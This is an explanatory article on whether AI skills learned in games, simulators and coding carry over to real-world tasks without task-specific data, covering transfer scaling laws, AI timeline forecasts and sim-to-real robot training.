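# Can AI skills learned in games, simulations and code carry over to real-world tasks without task-specific data?

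## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, transfer learning is the use of experience from one setting to improve a system's performance in another. Researchers call the first setting the source domain and the second the target domain. Games, simulators and programming problems are attractive source domains because a computer can easily generate large amounts of experience in them, which it can't do for most paid work. Unless skills learned in these settings carry over, someone has to gather data on each occupation before AI can automate it.

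A developer can train a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on its own, by making a thousand identical copies of a software repository with a missing feature and running an attempt in each copy at the same time. Nobody can repeat a court case, the founding of a business or an election campaign in this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew this contrast in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

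The copies also help identify which actions training should encourage. When every attempt starts from the same state, whatever the successful agent did differently is probably what made it succeed. Patel made this point in a conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson. In litigation, the judge, the facts and the opposing lawyers change from case to case, and the horizon (how long a task runs before anyone knows its outcome) can be years. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that practice requires an environment that a developer can reset, that allows many attempts, and that yields a reward. A lawsuit yields a reward of sorts when it ends, but a developer cannot reset it and try again.

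### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The question is how much target data a system still needs to reach a given level of performance in a target domain after it has trained on a source domain. Target data, also called domain-specific data, means examples, demonstrations or practice from the target domain. For a legal assistant, that would be past filings, lawyers' corrections to its drafts, or attempts at live legal matters. The claim that AI skills carry over "without task-specific data" can mean any of three things.

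| Claim | Target data it allows | What it would look like in legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Zero target data | None, at any stage of training | A system that has never met a legal text drafts a sound motion |
| Little target data | Some, but far less than training from scratch would take | A system drafts sound motions after 50 corrected examples, where an untrained one would need 1,000 |
| Nothing beyond pretraining | Whatever general text happens to contain | A model that has read case law among everything else drafts a sound motion with no further legal training |

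Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, for instance by guessing the next word of a news article. A language model rarely meets the zero-data condition because of this text, which includes statutes, judgments, textbooks and questions that tenants post on forums. A chatbot that drafts a motion without special legal training has still seen a great deal of law, so its success supports only the claim about pretraining.

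Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested how much this hidden supply matters by removing most of it for one subject, programming. They trained a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) on English text from before 1931, which predates the digital computer. They then gave models of this kind problems in Python, a programming language, with a few sample functions in the prompt and a hundred tries at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, including code. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small edit of a sample. In one case the model turned an encoding function into the matching decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

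With almost no target data, the models had only slight programming skill, which grew slowly with model size. The missing code may not explain the whole gap. Scanning old books introduces errors, and Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some later text also got through their filter, as shown by the model's knowledge of the United Nations. Their collection also contains case law, so even a model with a strict 1930 cutoff could not test the zero-data claim for legal work.

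### Measuring what transfer saves

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) formally defines transfer learning as using knowledge from one or more source domains and their tasks to improve the target's decision function, the rule that takes an input to an answer. This standard definition assumes some observations of the target as well as the source, so transfer without task-specific data is an extreme case of the field's usual problem.

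Transfer is the change in target performance that source training causes, and it can be positive, zero or negative. An agent that learned to clip every corner in a racing game might drive worse on a real road than one that had never played. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, call such harm a long-standing problem. They also note that transfer is most useful when the target has few or no labelled examples. Failures are also hardest to detect and correct in those cases.

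The saving factor is the amount of target data a system needs without source training divided by the amount it needs with source training to reach the same performance. If a robot needs 1,000 human demonstrations to learn to fold shirts from scratch but 50 after practising in a simulator, the factor is 1,000 / 50 = 20. A factor of 1 means that the source training saved nothing, and a factor below 1 means that it did harm. If the robot needs no demonstrations after practising in the simulator, the factor has no finite value, which is one reason to treat the claim that transfer needs no target data separately from the claim that it needs little.

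The phrase "for the same performance" matters because the reduction can depend on how well the robot has to perform. Suppose simulator practice cuts the number of demonstrations a robot needs from 200 to 4 when it has to succeed 60% of the time, but from 10,000 to 8,000 when it has to succeed 99% of the time. The factor is 50 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, and the second is the one relevant to a laundry. The time each remaining example takes also matters. Fifty shirt-folding demonstrations take an afternoon, but almost no company could run fifty product launches that take two years each, even though the factor is 20 in both cases.

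Published comparisons seldom allow a clean calculation of how much task-specific data pretraining saves. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. At the time, pretrained models were usually fine-tuned, meaning trained further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. GPT-3 instead received between 10 and 100 examples in its prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. The apparent saving is very large, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type and the fine-tuned models had been pretrained too. On several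 other tests GPT-3 scored below fine-tuned models, so those comparisons do not meet the condition of equal performance.

### The ways a system learns

GPT-3 used those examples through in-context learning, which means it adapted to a task from what was in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a bookkeeper can show a model three invoices with the right account codes and ask for the code on a fourth. Meta-learning, the broader process that produces such an ability, trains a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones from little experience. An agent that has explored a thousand different mazes and finds its way around the next one within minutes has meta-learned something about mazes. How well meta-learning works may depend on task diversity, meaning the number of training tasks and how much they vary.

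Brown and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one seen in training. The difference doesn't matter to a user who wants an invoice coded, but it is large for work with no close counterpart in the training data, since a model that only recognises tasks would gain little from a few examples of a new one.

"Zero-shot" also has two meanings. Brown and colleagues use it for a prompt that contains an instruction but no demonstrations, regardless of what the model read in training. The stricter meaning is performing a target task with no target data at all, as when a robot arm trained only in a simulator picks up a real cup on its first attempt. If the arm drops real cups more often than simulated ones, the loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

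Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, making actions that earn a reward more likely. For example, a program can play Go against itself and become more likely to choose moves that lead to wins. With language models, the action is a piece of text, often a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. This training needs many graded attempts, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers prefer a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests.

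The AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a task can have a definite answer and still lack a verifiable reward. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but finding out takes a laboratory. A program can instantly check whether a poem satisfies a list of formal constraints, even though there is no single right poem.

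A training environment combines a repeatable task with a scoring rule so that a model can practise the task by RL. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one called Calendar Gym, which the company Turing built. The agent has to schedule meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars, and must work out which calendar to use, what it is allowed to change and which step comes first. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named each calendar by its identifier, and about 40% when the same task described the calendars in ordinary language. A fairly small change in wording, within a single domain, therefore more than halved the success rate.

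### From blank agents to pretrained models

The hope that practice in games would yield general skill predates the current language models. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform with more than a thousand games as well as browser tasks such as filling in forms. Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, said in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that the most important product would be algorithms able to learn across many domains and apply that experience to a new problem. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, argued in a newsletter, *Issue 19* (2016), that environments were replacing static datasets as the resource laboratories would compete for, and named Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft as builders of rival platforms. Emma Brunskill, an RL specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a doubt that anticipates the court-case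 problem. Agents learn by making many mistakes, and she did not want a million students to miss out on fractions while a program worked out how to teach them.

The best-known result of that period is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It began with random moves and the rules of the game, and within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours. But the team trained a separate copy from scratch for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, observes that a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well. The learning procedure worked in all three games, but the skill did not transfer between them, so each new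 game required a full course of practice.

In a written debate with the investor Michael Burry and others in January 2026, Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, said that around 2017 most people expected general-purpose AI to come from training agents from scratch on ever harder tasks (Burry, Clark and colleagues, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*). Clark calls this a "tabula rasa" bet, in which a blank agent is put in some environments until it becomes smart. It produced agents that were superhuman at the tasks they had trained on, but it did not produce general intelligence. DeepMind (2021) likewise said that agents trained by RL had been unable to adapt what they had learned to new tasks, and blamed a shortage of varied training tasks.

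The researcher Shunyu Yao gave a different diagnosis in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao argued that the blank agents lacked prior knowledge, which pretraining on language later supplied. But in 2019 Yao had built an agent for text-based games on top of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, and despite GPT-2's pretraining, the agent took millions of steps to improve at a single game and did not transfer to new ones. Yao credits the later success to pretraining combined with letting the agent reason in words before it acts. This explanation is retrospective rather than experimental, and models also grew enormously in the same years, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

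RL then returned, this time applied to pretrained language models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what it called reasoning models. Developers of such models give a pretrained language model problems in mathematics and code, and reinforce the chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. The method resembles the one behind the game-playing programs, but the learner no longer starts from scratch. This makes transfer harder to study, because when a reasoning model does well at an unfamiliar job, the skill may come from the text it read, from its practice on code, or from target data that the developer collected and did not mention. Toner ran into this problem with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the product on new browsing tasks. It did not say whether that took large-scale practice, or only a little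 because the underlying model had already learned so much from mathematics and code.

Toner reduced the outlook for AI progress to two questions: where else, beyond mathematics and code, can a program grade answers to hard problems, and how far will gains in the graded subjects carry over to everything else? The second is the transfer question, and the laboratories' spending on training environments is largely a bet on the answer. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that plenty of generalisation is already visible. Patel called transfer an open empirical question in his June essay. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reported in November that he had since become far more optimistic about the pace of AI and expected it to match the best human experts in every field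 by 2030.

In 2025, Toner guessed at a version of the little-data claim. Automatic grading would spread to some further subjects, though these would make up only a small share of what people want from AI. The resulting skill would carry over well enough that many other domains would need only small, hand-picked datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each. Toner did not know how broad a domain would be. One dataset might cover all the work of a personal assistant, or developers might need separate ones for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting. At a thousand examples each, twenty broad jobs would take 20,000 examples, while five thousand narrow chores would take five million.

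## What forecasts assume about transfer between tasks

Any forecast of when AI will do most jobs assumes something about how much practice each job takes. If each domain takes a thousand examples, as Toner guesses, learning a one-minute chore takes about 17 hours of experience, while learning to do a year-long project takes a thousand years. Progress in coding and mathematics is a fair guide to when other work will follow only if skills learned on short, easily repeated tasks carry over to long ones.

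### Biological anchors and the cost of long tasks

The best-known early attempt to put numbers on this came in 2020 from Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when developers would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. The draft runs to more than 200 pages, and Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* credits it with a likely major influence on AI safety researchers. Most of its estimates, or "biological anchors", start from the size of the human brain and then multiply:

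training computation = number of samples × effective horizon length × computation per second of experience

Larger networks need more samples, about 1,700 × N^0.8 for a network with N parameters. The effective horizon length is how many seconds of experience the network needs to get one useful sample, that is, to find out whether a change in its behaviour helped. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company. Rare or noisy rewards make it longer.

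One of Cotra's examples was a system that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed an effective horizon of one hour and a network of about 3 billion parameters that performs 10^11 operations per second of experience. The formula then gives a training requirement of about 6.5 × 10^10 samples and 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. Training the same network would have cost about $65,000 with a horizon of one second and about $2 trillion with a horizon of one year.

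Cotra's model put the central date for transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. In Cotra's model and a 2023 successor, effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grew about 3.6-fold a year. The actual growth was 10.7-fold. The horizons made little difference to the date because the extreme cases roughly cancelled out, leaving an average near the middle case of hours to days.

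Faster growth also makes long horizons less of an obstacle. A horizon ten million times longer, roughly four months instead of one second, requires about 13 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year but only about 7 at 10.7-fold. So the missed date is weak evidence about whether long tasks need long training.

### Whether learning to learn needs long practice

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because of meta-learning. Cotra argued that an AI must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does to transform the economy, and that the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of data, is far less efficient. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had practised for thousands of subjective years, while professional players train for a few. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years.

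Researchers had used the same basic procedure for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra expected them to use it to produce a network with its own, faster way of learning. But to compare how well two networks learn, a developer has to let both learn something, and if the skill takes months to acquire, each comparison uses months of experience. Natural selection acted on animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra used those generation lengths as a rough first guess at the horizon, but allowed that the true figure could be much lower.

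The usual reply is that a system could learn most of what it needs from short tasks, which take less compute to train on, and then need only a small number of long examples. A trainee surgeon studies anatomy and practises stitches for years, and then needs hundreds of operations rather than millions. GPT-3 is some evidence for this, since its in-context learning came from predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon of any task.

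GPT-3's ability to do tasks from a few examples in its prompt counts against the strongest form of Cotra's argument, that fast learning can only come from long training episodes. It's weaker evidence about skills that take people months to learn, because the examples fit into a few pages and the model may only have recognised tasks it had already seen. Forecasters need to estimate how far longer examples can make up for short training episodes.

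### A measured law of transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured an exchange rate of this kind between English text and Python code. They trained language models of many sizes on Python alone, and trained others on English first and then on Python. For each pretrained model they worked out how much additional Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to predict unseen Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that a simple formula fits it:

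D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python used to fine-tune the pretrained model, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. D_T and D_F are measured in characters. For transfer from English text to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

A fresh model would need D_F + D_T characters to match a pretrained model that saw D_F. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the saving factor. For a model with a billion parameters (N = 10^9) the formula gives these values:

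| Python data used (D_F), characters | Effective data transferred (D_T), characters | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6.0 × 10^8 | about 600 |
| 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^9 | about 15 |
| 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^9 | about 1.3 |

Because α is small, a ten-thousandfold increase in Python data raises the contribution from English only about fivefold. Relative to the Python already available, English therefore adds a great deal to a few files but very little to a large archive. Similarly, in the earlier laundry example, simulator practice replaced most of the demonstrations needed for 60% reliability but few of those needed for 99%.

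The last row is also less secure than the others. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law where target data were scarce. They define scarce as at most a tenth of the data a model needs to get within 1% of its best possible performance. With plentiful data, their small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, and could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model trained from scratch could use. They call this ossification, and it is a case of negative transfer.

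Pretraining on data closer to Python helped, though less than Hernandez and colleagues had expected. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, such as C and Java, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For a model with a billion parameters and 10^8 characters of Python, that raises the saving factor from about 15 to about 33. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that a developer who can train entirely on the target should do so. If code in C and Java can replace only this much Python, it probably can't replace much experience of litigation.

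In the formula, β is about twice α, so making the model 10 times larger increases transferred data as much as collecting 100 times more Python data. A forecaster could conclude that bigger models will make up for missing target data, at least while the law holds.

Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether stray Python in the English text explained the result. Without any Python training, their larger models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. If the English text had contained that much Python, mixing in another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the effect was real transfer.

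The formula cannot describe zero-shot transfer. When D_F is zero, D_T is also zero, which implies that a model that has seen no Python gains nothing from pretraining on English. But in the experiments, the pretrained models could predict Python to some degree before any training on it. To get an estimate anyway, Hernandez and colleagues set D_F to a single character of Python. For a model the size of GPT-3, the formula then estimates that pretraining is worth 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. They call these figures speculative because they extrapolate to a dataset five orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest in the experiments and a model two orders of magnitude larger than the largest.

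The strongest claim about transfer is that skills carry over with no task-specific data, and this law does not cover that case. It also describes only how well a model predicts text, for one target, and Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether it would hold for reinforcement learning.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a model with 2.8 billion parameters to fit a different formula for prediction error, (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E. Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of target data, E is the error that no model can remove, and G is called the transfer gap. As pretraining grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero but G remains, so eventually only more target data can reduce the error much. If this formula holds, pretraining on a distant source domain eventually stops adding much, even if the data is cheap, and a forecast would need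 a separate G for each occupation.

### Applying the law to long tasks

Soon after the 2021 law appeared, one commentator applied it to Cotra's model. The example assumed a transformative task that requires 10^13 samples and has a horizon ten million times longer than the pretraining task. Training on it from scratch takes ten million times as much compute as training the same network on an equal number of short samples. A developer could instead pretrain a larger network on the short task and use transfer to replace nearly all of the long samples. A larger network takes more compute to pretrain but, according to the law, needs fewer long samples. Total compute was lowest with a network 1,163 times larger, which reduced it by a factor of about 17.

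The commentator called the calculation "super bogus". Nothing suggests that the constants for English and Python also apply to a short task and a transformative one, and different constants could give a very different answer. The law may also fail for networks of that size, which would be more than a hundred million times larger than any that Hernandez and colleagues trained.

The calculation also omits some of the computation. A network 1,163 times larger needs 1,163 times as much computation to run on each sample, but the calculation counts this only for the short samples. If it is counted for the long ones too, training this network would take about 33 times as much computation as training from scratch, rather than less. Even the network size that needs the least computation would take more than four times as much. The larger network still needs about 35 times fewer long samples. For a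 task like a product launch, that may matter more than the extra computation, because long samples can take years to collect, while a developer can buy more computers.

Cotra's formula also makes training compute strictly proportional to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with a toy task in which a program labels handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct label. They lengthened the horizon by making the learning algorithm credit each reward to many earlier labels as well as the latest one. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed a + b · h, where h is the horizon and a and b are constants, though the fit was worse at short horizons and for larger networks.

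Each learning step contains two kinds of noise. One comes from the task itself and doesn't depend on the horizon, h. The other comes from not knowing which action earned the reward, and it grows with h. The number of samples needed is therefore a + bh. If a is 1,000,000 and b is 10,000, going from 1 step to 100 only doubles the samples, from about 1 million to 2 million, but going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies them by about 50, to 101 million. Long horizons need fewer samples than Cotra's formula implies until the second kind of noise dominates. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether realistic tasks fall below that point.

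Their toy task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. Each digit is independent of the one before, there is nothing to explore, and rewards arrive constantly. A company founder may wait years for one clear result, so a long task could also need more training than the formula predicts. In a less artificial setting, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer than on the digits to use computation efficiently.

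Hilton and colleagues also made a crude estimate that a person would need between 50 and 500 hours of Dota 2 to match an idealised version of their agent after 5 billion interactions with the game, which makes the agent 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than a person. But their agents started from scratch, and the researchers expected pretraining to narrow the difference.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

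Recent forecasts rarely calculate the resources needed for long training episodes. Most extrapolate from what AI systems can already do, so the transfer question becomes how well performance on benchmark tasks carries over to real work. They usually start from the time horizon published by METR, an independent AI evaluator. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It describes what a finished system can do, so it differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns the experience needed for training.

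The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used this measure to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, its term for AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group forecast this arrival three to five years later than in its earlier models, largely because it assumed smaller gains from partly automated research.

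The model allows for the gap by counting coding as automated only at a very long horizon on the benchmark. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had cut this requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo also put the horizon's doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland at 4.5. With a 4-month doubling time, the cut brings the forecast forward by about six months, which is a sizeable shift to base on an impression of one AI model.

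The two forecasters also disagree about what the requirement should measure. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo reasons that an Automated Coder only has to improve fast enough to keep its horizon longer than the tasks it meets, so it doesn't have to handle the longest tasks from the start. Lifland did not fully follow this argument.

Estimates of the gap vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, estimates that the horizon at 50% success is about 20 times METR's figure on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On tasks drawn at random from an AI company's internal software work, it estimates a horizon of a half to a third of METR's figure.

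AI does better on tasks that are easy to check, because developers can train it on them and it can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes. Redwood Research also thinks judgement in unclear cases does not carry over well between domains. Outside the domains where a model has practised heavily, its judgement improves mainly through pretraining, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

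In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reported a much larger gap. Using the companies' own records, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular code may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate, although Redwood's is for 50% success.

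If horizons on real work double every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed for the benchmark, a threefold gap between the two delays a forecast by about 6 months and a 33-fold gap by about 20. Naam disputes that assumption. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap was widening. Early in the year, Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid widening. How fast the gap widens matters more than its present size, because a gap that keeps widening can delay a forecast indefinitely, whereas a fixed gap delays it only until steady growth closes the difference.

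By August the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to a measure taken from real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which benchmark horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and use revenue as a further check. In the simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the required uplift is 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

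Uplift on real projects already reflects whatever makes them harder than benchmarks, but it is difficult to measure. A METR study found an uplift factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift factor of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would lengthen the 21 months to about 33.

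In November, new evidence from inside Anthropic made the August forecast out of date. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, and put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

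All of this evidence comes from AI companies' own research and engineering. It directly addresses whether coding skill carries over to AI research, which is a fairly similar task. A forecast that extends to all white-collar work must also assume either that the skills carry over to that work or that automated researchers will find ways to get by with less data from the target tasks.

The August model has no separate term for data, so it in effect assumes that the supply of useful training data improves in step with algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland listed this among his reasons for expecting automated coding later than the model predicts. He guessed that including data would push the forecast a bit later, at least where developers can't rely entirely on synthetic data.

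## Robots trained in simulation

A robot that practises in the physical world wears out its parts and needs someone to put the objects back after each attempt. A simulator avoids both problems. Engineers can also give a simulated robot and a real one the same task and compare how often each succeeds, so robotics gives unusually direct evidence of how much real-world training data simulation can replace.

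Researchers transfer a policy from the simulator to the robot, usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. For walking robots, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) traces the gap between simulation and reality to three causes: the robot differs from its computer model, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators handle contact forces and soft surfaces badly. Robots with cameras have a further problem, because rendered images don't look quite like photographs.

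A skill learned in simulation can fail completely on real data. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to work out which way a Rubik's cube was facing from three camera images. When it was trained on rendered images that all had the same look, its estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and about 129 degrees on real ones. That is about as inaccurate as random guessing, which would be off by about 126 degrees on average.

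### Making reality look like one more variant

The standard remedy is domain randomization, changing the simulator's settings at random between attempts so that the policy can handle the real world as one more variant. When the OpenAI team varied the lighting, camera positions and materials in its rendered images, the error rose in simulation, to 6.5 degrees, but fell in reality, to 7.8 degrees.

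The same method works for physics. Kumar and colleagues trained a 12 kg four-legged robot with friction coefficients from 0.05, about as slippery as ice, to 4.5. They also varied its load up to 6 kg and its motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal. The OpenAI team randomized the delay between a command and the movement, the size and mass of the cube, and even gravity, which doesn't change in a laboratory. A policy that copes with all these variations can't depend on the fine details of any one simulated world, including those the simulator gets wrong.

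Someone has to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude real conditions, while ranges that are too wide make the policy overcautious or prevent it from learning the task. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Training starts in a single simulated world that uses values measured on the real hand. The program then repeatedly picks one setting, such as friction, moves it to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the average score over enough tests is high and narrows the range if the score is low.

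They compared automatic ranges with hand-picked ones on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. Two policies trained for the same time, about two weeks, did almost equally well in simulation, averaging 42.5 turns with hand-picked ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. On the real hand, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 turns and the one with automatic ranges 13.3. A policy that trained for longer, on still wider ranges, reached 32. Each real figure comes from only ten trials, but the simulated scores were clearly a poor guide to which policy would work better on the real hand.

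### How a policy identifies the real robot

Without memory, a policy has to use one way of moving that is tolerable in every world it trained in. It can do better with a memory of the last few moments, because how the robot responds to commands carries information about the world it is in. For example, if a foot slides further than the motors should have pushed it, the floor is probably slippery.

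Kumar and colleagues built this ability in explicitly:

1. In the simulator, one network compresses 17 facts about the current conditions (the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground) into eight numbers. The policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning, with those eight numbers as an extra input.
2. A real robot has no way to look up these facts. A second network therefore learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
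3. While the second network trains, the simulated robot walks on that network's own estimates, which are poor at first. The training data therefore includes plenty of stumbling, and not only smooth walking.
4. On the real robot the weights of both networks stay fixed. The second network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy chooses new joint positions a hundred times a second.

In simulated tests, under conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded 62.4% of the time with randomization alone and 73.5% with the estimating network. It succeeded 76.2% of the time when given the true eight numbers, so estimating them from half a second of experience produced about four-fifths of the improvement that came from knowing them exactly. An earlier method that also adapted to new conditions needed four to eight minutes of walking on the real robot, which could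 fall during that time. The team also poured oil on a plastic sheet and had the robot cross it with its feet wrapped in plastic. The estimates changed as soon as its feet began to slip, and it got across in 90% of its runs.

The OpenAI hand acquired a similar ability without a network designed to provide it. Its policy had a memory, an internal state that carried over from one moment to the next, and Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that it stored facts about the hand and the cube. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory in the middle of a trial, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. Another small network, given only the contents of the memory, correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time.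 Its predictions about the cube's mass were right only 50 to 60% of the time, barely better than chance, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

Both systems are examples of meta-learning, but during deployment they learn only the physics of one familiar task. For example, adjusting to an unusually large cube does not help a robot hand learn to tie a shoelace.

### What the early successes cost in real data

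The Rubik's cube hand is probably the most famous of these systems, though it was not reliable. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. The policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. In ten trials on the real hand, the best version completed half of a full scramble 60% of the time and the whole scramble 20% of the time. With so few trials, the true success rate for the whole scramble could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 51%. The cube in these trials contained sensors that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand completed half a scramble in 20% of trials and never a whole one. The policy never trained on real attempts, but the team recorded how the physical hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match, which improved the results considerably.

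Walking robots also needed some real-world data at first. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports work on ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors are very hard to model with equations. The researchers recorded the real motors, trained a network to predict the force each would produce, and used that network in the simulator. The resulting policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, a quarter faster than the robot's previous record. When they replaced the network with an idealised motor, or with formulas they had spent more than a week tuning, the real robot fell before taking a step. The recordings were target data, but they weren't specific to any task, so the same motor model also worked for training the robot to get up after a fall.

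Robots trained in simulation can also handle some conditions that the simulator left out. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal only on rigid hills and steps. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, undergrowth and running water without a camera. It also climbed steps with a 10 kg load, which the simulator had never included. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, the policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

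Kumar and colleagues trained a walking policy without any real data, even the motor recordings. Training took about a day on a desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 140 days of walking. The robot never failed in trials on sand, mud or tall grass. It got down a flight of stairs in 70% of attempts, although its training had included no stairs, and crossed heaps of cement and pebbles in 80%.

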